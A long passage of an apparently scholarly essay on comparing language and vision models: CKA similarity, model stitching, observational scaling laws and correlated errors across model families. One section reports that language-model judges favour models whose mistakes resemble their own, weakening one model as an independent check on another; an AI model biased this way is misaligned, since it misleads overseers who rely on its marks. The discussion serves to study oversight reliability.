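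The image–caption test doesn't examine functions. Suppose a vision model places a picture of a dog near one of a wolf, and a language model does the same with captions. Their overlap score would be the same whether their vectors represented animals or things that usually accompany animals, such as fur and grass in photographs and certain words in captions. Both models might also reflect what people like to photograph and write about, which is only part of reality. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

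The biases that Gröger and colleagues found have been seen as a practical form of Fodor's problem, since larger models provide more opportunities for accidental matches. The comparison is loose because Gröger and colleagues studied chance similarity between two models, while Fodor's problem remains even when a correlation is perfectly reliable. Calibration can show that a match is not accidental without showing what the matching vectors are about.

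Huh and colleagues could accept the weaker claim and keep most of their empirical work, because their three causes explain why models might develop similar structures whether or not those structures are about reality. The weaker claim is also enough to predict how an untested network will arrange its inputs. Predicting what the network will do with those inputs requires knowing which of its later parts use the vectors and how, which neither CKA nor neighbour overlap measures.

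## Whether similar representations mean similar reasoning

Similarity scores can mislead because they ignore how a network uses its vectors. Two networks could compute the same thing from different representations, or different things from the same representation. A network small enough to work out by hand shows that both are possible.

### Separating representation from function

Take a network with two layers of weights and no other operations. Its hidden representation is *W₁x* and its output is *y = W₂W₁x*. Choose any matrix *G* that has an inverse, and replace *W₁* with *GW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂G⁻¹*. The output stays the same for every possible input, because

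W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x

but the hidden representation is now *GW₁x*.

Suppose that *x* has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, that *W₁* passes them on unchanged, and that *G* multiplies the first by 10 and leaves the second alone. The covariances between the old and new representations are 10 and 1, so the numerator of CKA is 10² + 1² = 101. The variances are 1 and 1 in the old representation and 100 and 1 in the new one. Therefore

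CKA = 101 / (√(1² + 1²) · √(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71

These two networks always produce the same outputs, yet their CKA is well below 1. With 100 coordinates instead of two, stretching one coordinate tenfold would lower CKA to about 0.2.

Networks with identical hidden representations can also compute different things. Suppose the two coordinates are a fruit's size and ripeness, and the hidden layers of two networks both pass them on unchanged. If one network's second layer outputs the size and the other's outputs the ripeness, the CKA of their hidden layers is exactly 1, but their outputs are uncorrelated.

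Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every setting of the weights that lets a two-layer linear network solve a task optimally. In a task that required linking items to their places in a hierarchy, some optimal weights gave the items hidden vectors that formed an elephant when plotted. Braun and colleagues call such a representation task-agnostic, because the similarities between the inputs' hidden vectors depend on which optimal weights the network has. In a task-specific representation, the training data alone determine those similarities.

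The internal activity of networks with non-linear operations can also change without changing their predictions. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the activity of those neurons for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

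### Why trained networks might agree anyway

If so many representations work, something must explain why trained networks often have similar ones. Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs is enough to explain this similarity, because task-agnostic solutions can have both.

Robustness to noise in the weights, however, requires a task-specific representation. The earlier example shows why, if the original *W₂* also passes its input on unchanged. The hidden activity multiplies any error in *W₂*, and *W₂* multiplies any error in *W₁*. For small random errors of equal size in all the weights, the added error in the output is proportional to the average squared length of the hidden vector plus the sum of the squared weights in *W₂*. That total is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 101 + 1.01 ≈ 102 for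 the stretched one, so the stretched network is about 25 times as sensitive.

Training methods that favour small weights may push networks towards task-specific representations. If two networks were both trained this way, a high similarity score is better evidence that they perform similar tasks. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of training, not a general principle, and say that it needs justification in each case. They also found two different kinds of task-specific solution, so even networks with task-specific representations can compute the same function and score as less than perfectly similar.

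### Model stitching

Model stitching is a more functional test, in which researchers join part of one network to part of another and see whether the combination works. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it for convolutional networks. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the first layers of network A, the sender, on an input.
2. Pass the result through a small trainable layer, the stitch, which is usually linear.
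3. Run the remaining layers of network B, the receiver, on the output of the stitch.
4. Train only the stitch, then compare the combined network's accuracy with B's own.

A stitch can undo some differences that lower CKA, so a lower score isn't a reason to expect stitching to fail. In the two-coordinate example, a stitch that multiplies by *G⁻¹* joins the stretched network to the original one perfectly. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that the alignment of two representations can set an upper limit on the error after stitching, so a high score can be a reason to expect stitching to work.

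In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (September 2026) reported stitching together two language models with different architectures, the recurrent RWKV and the Transformer Pythia. They trained one small network, the adapter, to convert either model's vectors into the other's at any layer. Its training rewarded accurate reconstruction and agreement between the models' vectors, not correct answers. The combined models could still answer multiple-choice questions, and one that ran Pythia's first five layers and RWKV's last 27 was about as accurate as RWKV alone.

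However, no combination matched Pythia, and all became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Kotama and colleagues had also chosen a favourable pair, since both models have 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer, and both first trained on the Pile. The best-preserved combination took only five layers from Pythia, so it may show little more than that the models encode tokens in convertible ways in their early layers. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), linear stitches failed to recover the receiver's full performance even between Transformers of the same family.

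A poor result can come from how researchers train the stitch. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined the image-only model DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text. They placed the join after the second of 24 layers. When they trained the stitch directly on the task, the combined model classified 25.1 per cent of satellite images correctly. Accuracy rose to 51.7 per cent when they first trained the same stitch to reproduce SigLIP 2's final vectors. The two models were the same in both cases, so the lower figure did not measure their compatibility.

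Mai and colleagues also trained the stitch to match SigLIP 2's or DINOv2's vectors at the join. The match was very close, but the receiver's final vectors could still be far from those it produces on its own, especially when the join was early. The researchers suggest that small mismatches grow as they pass through the remaining layers.

### When a successful stitch misleads

A stitch can also succeed where the networks have almost nothing in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise background colours in images without digits, and another to recognise digits in grey images. They then trained a stitch to sort the coloured images using the digit network's ten output classes. The combination was 100 per cent accurate wherever they joined the networks, even though the colour network was given no information about the shapes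 of digits.

They also replaced the sender with random noise, choosing a random vector for each class and scattering artificial examples around it. A stitch from these clusters to a network trained on ImageNet photographs reached 96.6 per cent accuracy at the third of the six joins they tried, and 100 per cent at the later ones.

Smith and colleagues think this works because the inputs to the stitch form well-separated clusters. The stitch only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label. A linear map can send ten cluster centres, one per class, to any ten targets if no centre is a linear combination of the others. When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. Clustering may also explain a surprising earlier result in *Model Stitching* by Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), who found that late layers of one network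 could stand in for much earlier layers of another. They suspected that the stitches were not recovering the representations the receiver normally uses.

Even without artificial clusters, a stitch can rely on information that the sender doesn't use. In the fruit example, the network that outputs size still has ripeness in its hidden layer, so it would stitch perfectly into the network that outputs ripeness. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) raises this as a general problem with stitching, which can use directions that don't affect the sender's behaviour.

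These objections apply most strongly when researchers train a stitch on labels for a few classes. They apply less to the RWKV–Pythia adapter, which had to learn, without answer labels, to convert vectors for ordinary text. But its success doesn't show that the two models use the same information to choose an answer.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They adjust an image of random noise until the sender's representation of it nearly matches its representation of a real photograph. The receiver may still represent the two images differently. They then train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to the adjusted image, and test the stitched network on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same cues, the receiver responds to both images alike and the stitch learns a useful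 conversion; otherwise, it learns the wrong one.

In one experiment, the sender network had learned from pictures in which a coloured pixel indicated the class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary pictures. Their deeper layers appeared highly similar under ordinary stitching, but agreement fell to chance under the stricter test. Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard for how similar two networks are. The test is still an improvement, because it can detect a difference the researchers deliberately created.

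### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

In May 2026, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang looked for the same separation between representation and function in working language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* covers 16 models from eight families and 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main analysis compares 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion, are used to check the effect of size. For each problem, the researchers recorded each layer's vector at the last token of the prompt.

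Usama and Chang then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from these vectors whether the model would answer correctly. They split each model into an earlier and a later stage at the layer where the probe first beat chance. Average CKA between models was 0.875 in the earlier stage and 0.274 in the later one. CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They conclude that language models encode problems in similar ways but differ in how they produce answers.

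They also found that the models' representations were more similar on problems that most of them failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. If similar representations reflected a shared way of reaching the right answer, one would expect the opposite. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions but only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

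Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs from the other subjects because it allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this task-constraint explanation of agreement after seeing the result and have not tested it. For the other subjects, they note that models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt when problems were hard, which could blur the differences between models. Their evidence is a moderate correlation in six models.

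### How strong the evidence is

The CKA scores are not corrected for chance, and about 200 problems is a small sample for vectors with thousands of coordinates. The formula for chance similarity gives a score of about 0.5 on the 201 hard problems for two unrelated models with an effective dimension of 200, so the high scores may overstate how similar the models are. The difference between hard and easy problems is more reliable, because it also appears in neighbour overlap (0.645 against 0.584), which has a chance level below 0.03.

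The bias can only raise scores, so it can't explain a score as low as 0.274. But the paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", without explaining how both figures can be right. The two figures may come from different groupings of the layers, in which case the size of the drop depends on the grouping.

The choice of token also limits what the drop can show about reasoning. At the end of a prompt, a model's last layers prepare the first token of its reply. Two models could plan the same solution but begin with different words, and their late vectors would differ for that reason alone. If a model writes out its working, most of the reasoning happens after the point where Usama and Chang took their vectors. When they asked for step-by-step answers, the drop shrank from 0.60 to 0.52, but they still took the vectors before any steps appeared.

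The paper also argues that models share information about correctness without using it. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66 per cent of the time, about three points better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. The paper doesn't explain how a probe for vectors of one length can work on another model's vectors of a different length.

To test whether models use this information, Usama and Chang deleted the directions that best predicted correctness. Only 1.5 per cent of answers changed, but the test covered just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test, on problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 per cent of answers changed. Neither result shows that shared representations play no part in answering. The deleted directions might only track how familiar a question is, and a model could answer without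 them while relying on other shared directions.

Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on both CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). The CKA difference alone could be largely an effect of the measure, but the chance level of neighbour overlap for 800 problems is under 0.01, so the networks' shared Transformer design is the more likely explanation. These results don't show how similar an untrained Transformer and an untrained state-space model would be.

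### Late layers that differ but convert

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) seem to contradict the drop in later layers. They fitted a linear map plus a constant from the final vectors of a Qwen model to those of a Llama model, then read the converted vectors with Llama's output head, which turns a vector into a choice of token. On 100 multiple-choice questions, this combination got about 70 per cent right, as did Qwen alone. Vectors from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the model gave no correct answers.

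The late-layer results are compatible, because a fitted linear map, like a stitch, can undo differences that reduce CKA. Both models' final vectors must also contain enough information to choose the next token, so a map between them may succeed even if the models made that choice in different ways. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated strongly (0.90) with how similarly the two tokenizers split text. Gorbett and Jana say their result is not evidence of shared reasoning.

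Their zeros for the middle layers are harder to interpret because they appear to have sent the converted vectors straight to Llama's output head, skipping its remaining layers. Llama's own middle vectors might also fail that test, so the zeros don't establish that the middle layers are incompatible.

### What a similarity score can support

A high similarity score, once corrected for chance, is a reason to expect that a simple classifier built for one model will also work for another after a linear conversion. Gorbett and Jana's experiments with embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, support this expectation. A film review classifier trained on Google's vectors was 94.5 per cent accurate, and 93.1 per cent accurate on converted vectors from OpenAI. A researcher who fits the conversion and checks it on new examples could reasonably expect to find the same distinctions in both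 models.

She can't infer from the score that the models use those distinctions for the same purpose or compute them in the same way. Usama and Chang go further and argue that findings about induction heads should generalise across architectures because the earlier layers of their models have high CKA. They can't test this claim with their own models, which all have attention heads. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, they needed interchange interventions to find Mamba's one-token delay in induction, which the feature scores didn't show.

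## Benchmark scores and errors across language model families

Researchers can't examine the mechanisms of many commercial language models, because the developers release only the outputs. Data on behaviour is much easier to collect, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered thousands of questions. Researchers can look for patterns across models without knowing how any of them reaches an answer, then test whether those patterns hold for models and inputs that aren't on the leaderboards.

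### Compute and the scores of one family

A model family is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Within a family, performance usually improves with compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A scaling law is a formula for the improvement, and a common form is

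log Eₘ ≈ β_f · log Cₘ + α_f

where *Eₘ* is the error of model *m*, *Cₘ* is its compute, and *β_f* and *α_f* are constants for its family *f*. Researchers can fit the constants on small models and use them to predict how a larger one will perform.

The constants in a scaling law fitted to one model family don't carry over to another. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers typically keep the architecture and training data the same when they fit such a law, and that even the law's form may depend on the type of architecture.

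Training compute is also an imperfect scale for comparing model families. Falcon-180B took 4.5 times as much compute to train as Llama-2-70B, but both scored about 70 per cent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Still, compute predicted overall performance moderately well when Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* pooled results from 11 architectures at 36 sizes. Overall performance rose with scale in a fairly smooth S-shaped curve.

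### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed using benchmark scores as the common scale. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. All 77 were base models, meaning their developers had not yet trained them to follow instructions.

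They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then a second combination that accounts for as much of the remaining differences as possible, and so on. Each model's values on the first few combinations form its capability vector, *Sₘ*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the laws are called "observational" because researchers estimate these vectors from observed scores.

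The proposal has three parts:

Bᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ

Sₘ ≈ θ_f · log Cₘ + ν_f

Yₘ ≈ σ(β · Sₘ + α)

In the first line, *Bᵢₘ* is model *m*'s result on benchmark *i*, and the weights *γᵢ* are the same for every family. In the second, *θ_f* and *ν_f* describe how efficiently family *f* turns compute into capability. The third predicts accuracy *Yₘ* on a new task, where *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The third line has no family-specific parameters, so two models with the same capability vector should do equally well on the new task even if they come from different families.

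Suppose there is only one capability, and that family A reaches a value of 1 with 10²² operations while the less efficient family B needs 10²³. If the new task has *β* = 2 and *α* = −3, the prediction for both models is *σ*(−1), or about 27 per cent. If ten times as much compute brings family A to a value of 2, the prediction for its larger model is *σ*(1), or about 73 per cent.

The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family that Ruan and colleagues could check, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

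The 97 per cent is less remarkable than it looks. With eight benchmarks, three components would explain at least 37.5 per cent of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. The models also ranged from 70 million to 180 billion weights, and a large, well-trained model will beat a tiny one on almost any test. Ruan and colleagues also did not rescale the benchmarks, so a benchmark on which all models score similarly contributes little to the total variation, and the components could fit it badly without lowering the 97 per cent much. Predictions for new models and tasks are a better test.

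### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law on the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the results of the other 30. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models failed at them and larger ones suddenly succeeded. These included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and arithmetic. For arithmetic, they used a stricter cutoff so that the weaker models would not already have mastered the task. The capability vectors predicted where performance would start to rise, much more accurately than compute did.

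The method also worked for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Using only data from weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, and programming scores contributed heavily to the prediction. They also predicted how much it would help stronger models to write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem.

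In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas, and that September they checked them against 20 models released since then. The predictions were reasonable, including for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, though they were somewhat inaccurate for mathematics problems without written reasoning. In a separate test, on converting words into phonetic symbols, the forecast did not exactly match the actual trend. They suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the abilities this task needs.

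These tests mostly extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones, and many families had models in both the fitting and test sets. For example, the law was fitted partly on Llama-2-7B and tested partly on Llama-2-70B. Success therefore shows that the patterns extend to stronger models, but it is weaker evidence that they extend to a family unlike any in the sample.

Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully selected models could replace the 47 with little loss of accuracy, while random selections of even 16 or 20 models did much worse. They selected whole families to cover a wide range of abilities, including some that specialise in programming. This partly answers Trott's worry about sampling, because a researcher without a representative sample can still choose models that differ in the respects she needs to predict.

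The Phi models, trained largely on text written by other models, depart from the usual pattern. Phi-2 and Falcon-40B scored within about a point of each other on MMLU and on a test of school science. On a multilingual test that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, Falcon scored 78 per cent and Phi-2 scored 53, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A researcher who had tested only knowledge and science would have had no reason to expect this gap. The vectors can capture it only because the eight benchmarks include a multilingual test.

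### State-space, reasoning and diffusion models

All 77 of the original models are Transformers, so the agreement among the 21 families is weak evidence about other architectures. The 20 later models include Jamba, a hybrid with Mamba layers, but one hybrid isn't enough to show whether the law holds for hybrids in general, let alone for pure state-space models.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers more direct evidence about architecture by comparing models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. When the mixture of training data stayed the same, models with the same loss had a similar spread of capabilities, even when the researchers randomised the architecture. The relation between loss and capability varied greatly between tasks, and for some tasks a lower loss did not always mean a better score.

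If this holds widely, a developer could train a new architecture on a familiar mixture of text, measure its loss and use existing models to estimate its scores. But the relation is unlikely to hold for every task. A model with a fixed-size state must fail to recall items from a long enough list, while a Transformer with the same average loss might still succeed.

Reasoning-trained models learn to write long working before they answer. Their scores depend on how much working they write, which training compute does not measure. Ruan and colleagues tested only simple ways of prompting a model and left methods that use more computation when answering for later work. The third line of their law might still hold for reasoning-trained models, since it relies on scores rather than compute, but their tests don't establish that. The 77 models also included no diffusion language models, which refine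 a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

Later work on scaling laws gives further reasons for caution when generalising across models of different families or sizes. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier method of predicting benchmark scores for ignoring systematic differences between families. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models, found that estimates of a model's performance were generally most accurate when they came from other models of similar size.

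### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two models can have the same score but get different questions right. If each answers half of a test correctly, they might even have no correct answers in common. Comparing their mistakes therefore gives more information than comparing their scores.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale. (The lead author is the computer scientist Elliot Kim, not the philosopher who wrote about jade.) They used three datasets:

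- the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face
- the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard
- the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

Two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong often chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and there the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

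Random choice is a low baseline, however, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Suppose two models that don't know the answer to a question each pick the three wrong options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If they choose independently, they will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Much of the agreement on Helm could therefore come from how people wrote the questions, and a third model with an unfamiliar architecture might well choose the same wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this.

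For the CVs, the researchers compared each model's ratings with the ratings they had assigned by hand to 450 of the pairings. The differences between a model's ratings and the human ratings correlated across models at about 0.65 on average. This correlation should also be compared with a baseline above zero, because the differences for each pairing all include the same human rating. If the human ratings and the models' ratings all contained independent errors of equal size, the correlation would be 0.5.

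### Developer, base architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to the agreement between two models when the other characteristics stay the same. The first two columns of the table show how often the models agree on errors, and the third shows the correlation between rating differences. The last row adds up the estimated effects of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average. For CVs, "accurate" means close to the human ratings.

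| | Hugging Face | Helm | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair from different developers | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added if the developer is the same | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Added if the base architecture is the same | 0.076 | not available | not available |
| Added if both models are more accurate | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.086 |

On Helm, two accurate models from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, a higher rate than for two models of average accuracy from the same company. Kim and colleagues conclude that models make more similar mistakes as they improve, even when the models appear to differ.

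The estimate of 0.076 for "base architecture" doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are further-trained versions of another developer's model, so two models with the same base architecture may also share starting weights and most of their training text. The paper's small standard errors also overstate the precision of its estimates, because the 60,726 pairs come from only 349 models and each model appears in 348 pairs.

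Model names can also be misleading. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Whatever the reason, a researcher who counted them as independent observations would overestimate how many distinct models they had studied.

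An error in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, two models that give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. As models become more accurate, this will happen more often and account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

### A measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Kim and colleagues used only each model's chosen answer. But a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 is almost the same as one that gives them 0.49 and 0.51, although the two choose different answers. CAPA therefore uses the probabilities themselves. It also includes the questions that one or both models get right.

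The observed agreement on a question is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Averaged over all questions, it is

c_obs = average of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options *o*. Accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure also needs the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

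c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(k − 1)

Here *p̄₁* and *p̄₂* are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *k* is the number of options in a question. The final score is

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

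Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

CAPA can also rise just because models become more confident. Two identical models score 0 if they give each of two options a probability of 0.5 on every question, and 1 if they are always certain (unless they are also always right, in which case the score is undefined). If stronger models are more confident, that could explain part of the trend. However, Goel and colleagues saw consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern using only the models' chosen answers. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity was only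 slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The two studies are only partly independent, because both used models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

On architecture, Goel and colleagues say only that alternatives such as Mamba "may not be enough to increase diversity", based on a preliminary analysis. This fits the idea that many errors come from the questions or the training text, but it is too little evidence to predict how a state-space model's errors will compare with a Transformer's.

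Robert Geirhos and colleagues argue that systems with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can indicate mechanisms. Cao's view of multiple realisability partly supports this, because fewer mechanisms would produce the same successes and errors than would produce the same successes alone. But tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys can also lead different mechanisms to the same errors. Shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though they may be a good guide to which questions another model will get wrong.

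### Using one model to check another

Correlated errors matter whenever people treat a second model as an independent check. Some leaderboards use one language model to mark the answers of others. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. A judge's scores can therefore show a pattern across families that appears only because the judge shares the errors of the models it marks.

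Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random and independently, the chance that all 20 would reject an applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so this figure does not measure error alone, but the models' ratings were far from independent.

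### Underspecification

The evidence so far comes from inputs much like those researchers have already used to compare the models. On unfamiliar inputs, even networks with the same architecture and the same test score can behave differently. The usual explanation is underspecification, which means that many different solutions fit the training data and objective equally well, so networks can learn different ones.

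Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2020 and illustrated it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of *b* − 1/*D*, where *b* is the number of people each case infects per day and *D* is the number of days a case stays infectious. If *b* is 0.4 and *D* is 5, the rate is 0.2. If *b* is 0.3 and *D* is 10, the rate is also 0.2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two. But the number of people each case infects in total is *b* · *D*, which is 2 in the first epidemic and 3 in the second. The first stops growing when half the population is still susceptible, and the second when only a third is. Two forecasters could therefore fit the early data equally well but predict very different peaks.

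Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model, so they have far more ways to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, among other fields. In one case, they compared networks that detected eye disease in photographs and differed only in their random seed. The networks performed about equally well on the usual test, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

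Tom McCoy and colleagues gave an especially clear example in the same year. They took BERT, an early Transformer language model from Google, and trained it further 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs used the same starting BERT weights and the same examples, and differed only in the seed. On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object change places, such as "Maria called Tom" and "Tom called Maria", where the first does not imply the second.

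In ordinary training examples, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it. A network can do well by using either the shared words or their order, and the standard test hardly distinguishes the two strategies. Results from any one of the 100 networks would have predicted the others' scores on the standard test well, but their behaviour on the swapped sentences poorly.

The problem persisted with newer training methods. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues reported that when they trained small Transformers of the same design on simple tasks and tested them on longer inputs than they had trained on, the results fell into two clusters, with some seeds generalising and others failing. The average over seeds may therefore describe no individual network well. These were small networks on artificial tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the largest models would vary. To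 measure that directly, a developer would have to train such a model several times, at great expense.

Underspecification is compatible with the regularities in benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues could predict scores across families because the new tasks drew on abilities that their benchmarks already measured, and because the families in the sample varied in those abilities. Benchmark scores therefore support predictions within the range of models and tasks that researchers have sampled. The standard score didn't determine how a network would handle the swapped sentences, so testing more networks with the same score, however many, wouldn't have made the prediction safer. A researcher who wants to know how an untested model will handle such inputs needs results on inputs of that kind, preferably from several seeds.

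## Separating architecture from shared data, objectives and starting weights

Suppose a researcher finds the same feature in twenty language models with different architectures, all trained on the same web text. As with Pythia and Mamba, either any good language model develops the feature, or only models trained on that text do. Both explanations predict that all twenty models will have it, so studying more models trained on that text can't show which is right.

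A single model trained on different text would help more. Suppose that model would certainly have the feature if the first explanation were true, and would have a 10 per cent chance of having it if the second were true. Finding the feature would then multiply the odds in favour of the first explanation by ten.

The twenty models still support some predictions. If the next model has a new architecture but is trained on the same web text, both explanations predict that it will have the feature. The researcher needs to know which explanation is right only if the model's data or objective will also differ from those of the twenty.

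### How much twenty similar models are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated observations are worth. Suppose *n* measurements each have variance *σ²* and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of *m* independent measurements has variance *σ²/m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

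With 20 models and a correlation of 0.6, *m* is 20/12.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models of the same sort hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.1, *m* would be about 6.9 for the same 20 models.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 0.6 is invented and the formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated. The right value also depends on the property being studied, since two models could make very similar mistakes in an exam but have their induction heads in unrelated places. The formula still shows why finding models with less in common is usually better than finding more models. Researchers have to vary the shared factors one at a time to learn which ones matter.

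### Varying the data and the task

Zeyu Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, first tested the effect of shared data. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, task and amount of data, and varied the share of training examples the two had in common from none to all. The networks included image classifiers, small language models and autoencoders that compress and rebuild images. In nearly every case, the similarity between the two networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose steadily with the share of common examples, even on test inputs unlike the training data. The few exceptions were autoencoders.

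They then varied the task but kept the images the same. Each image combined one of eight shapes, one of ten digits and one of ten colours. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each named two attributes, one of them shared. At the highest level, both named all three. CKA rose with each level, so a shared task can make networks more alike without any change in their data.

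However, the tasks also became more detailed as they became more similar. A network that names only the shape can discard the digit and the colour, while one that names all three attributes must keep them all to distinguish 800 classes instead of eight. This added detail may account for some of the increase in CKA. Comparing two networks that both name only the shape would help to separate the two effects, because their tasks would be identical but simple.

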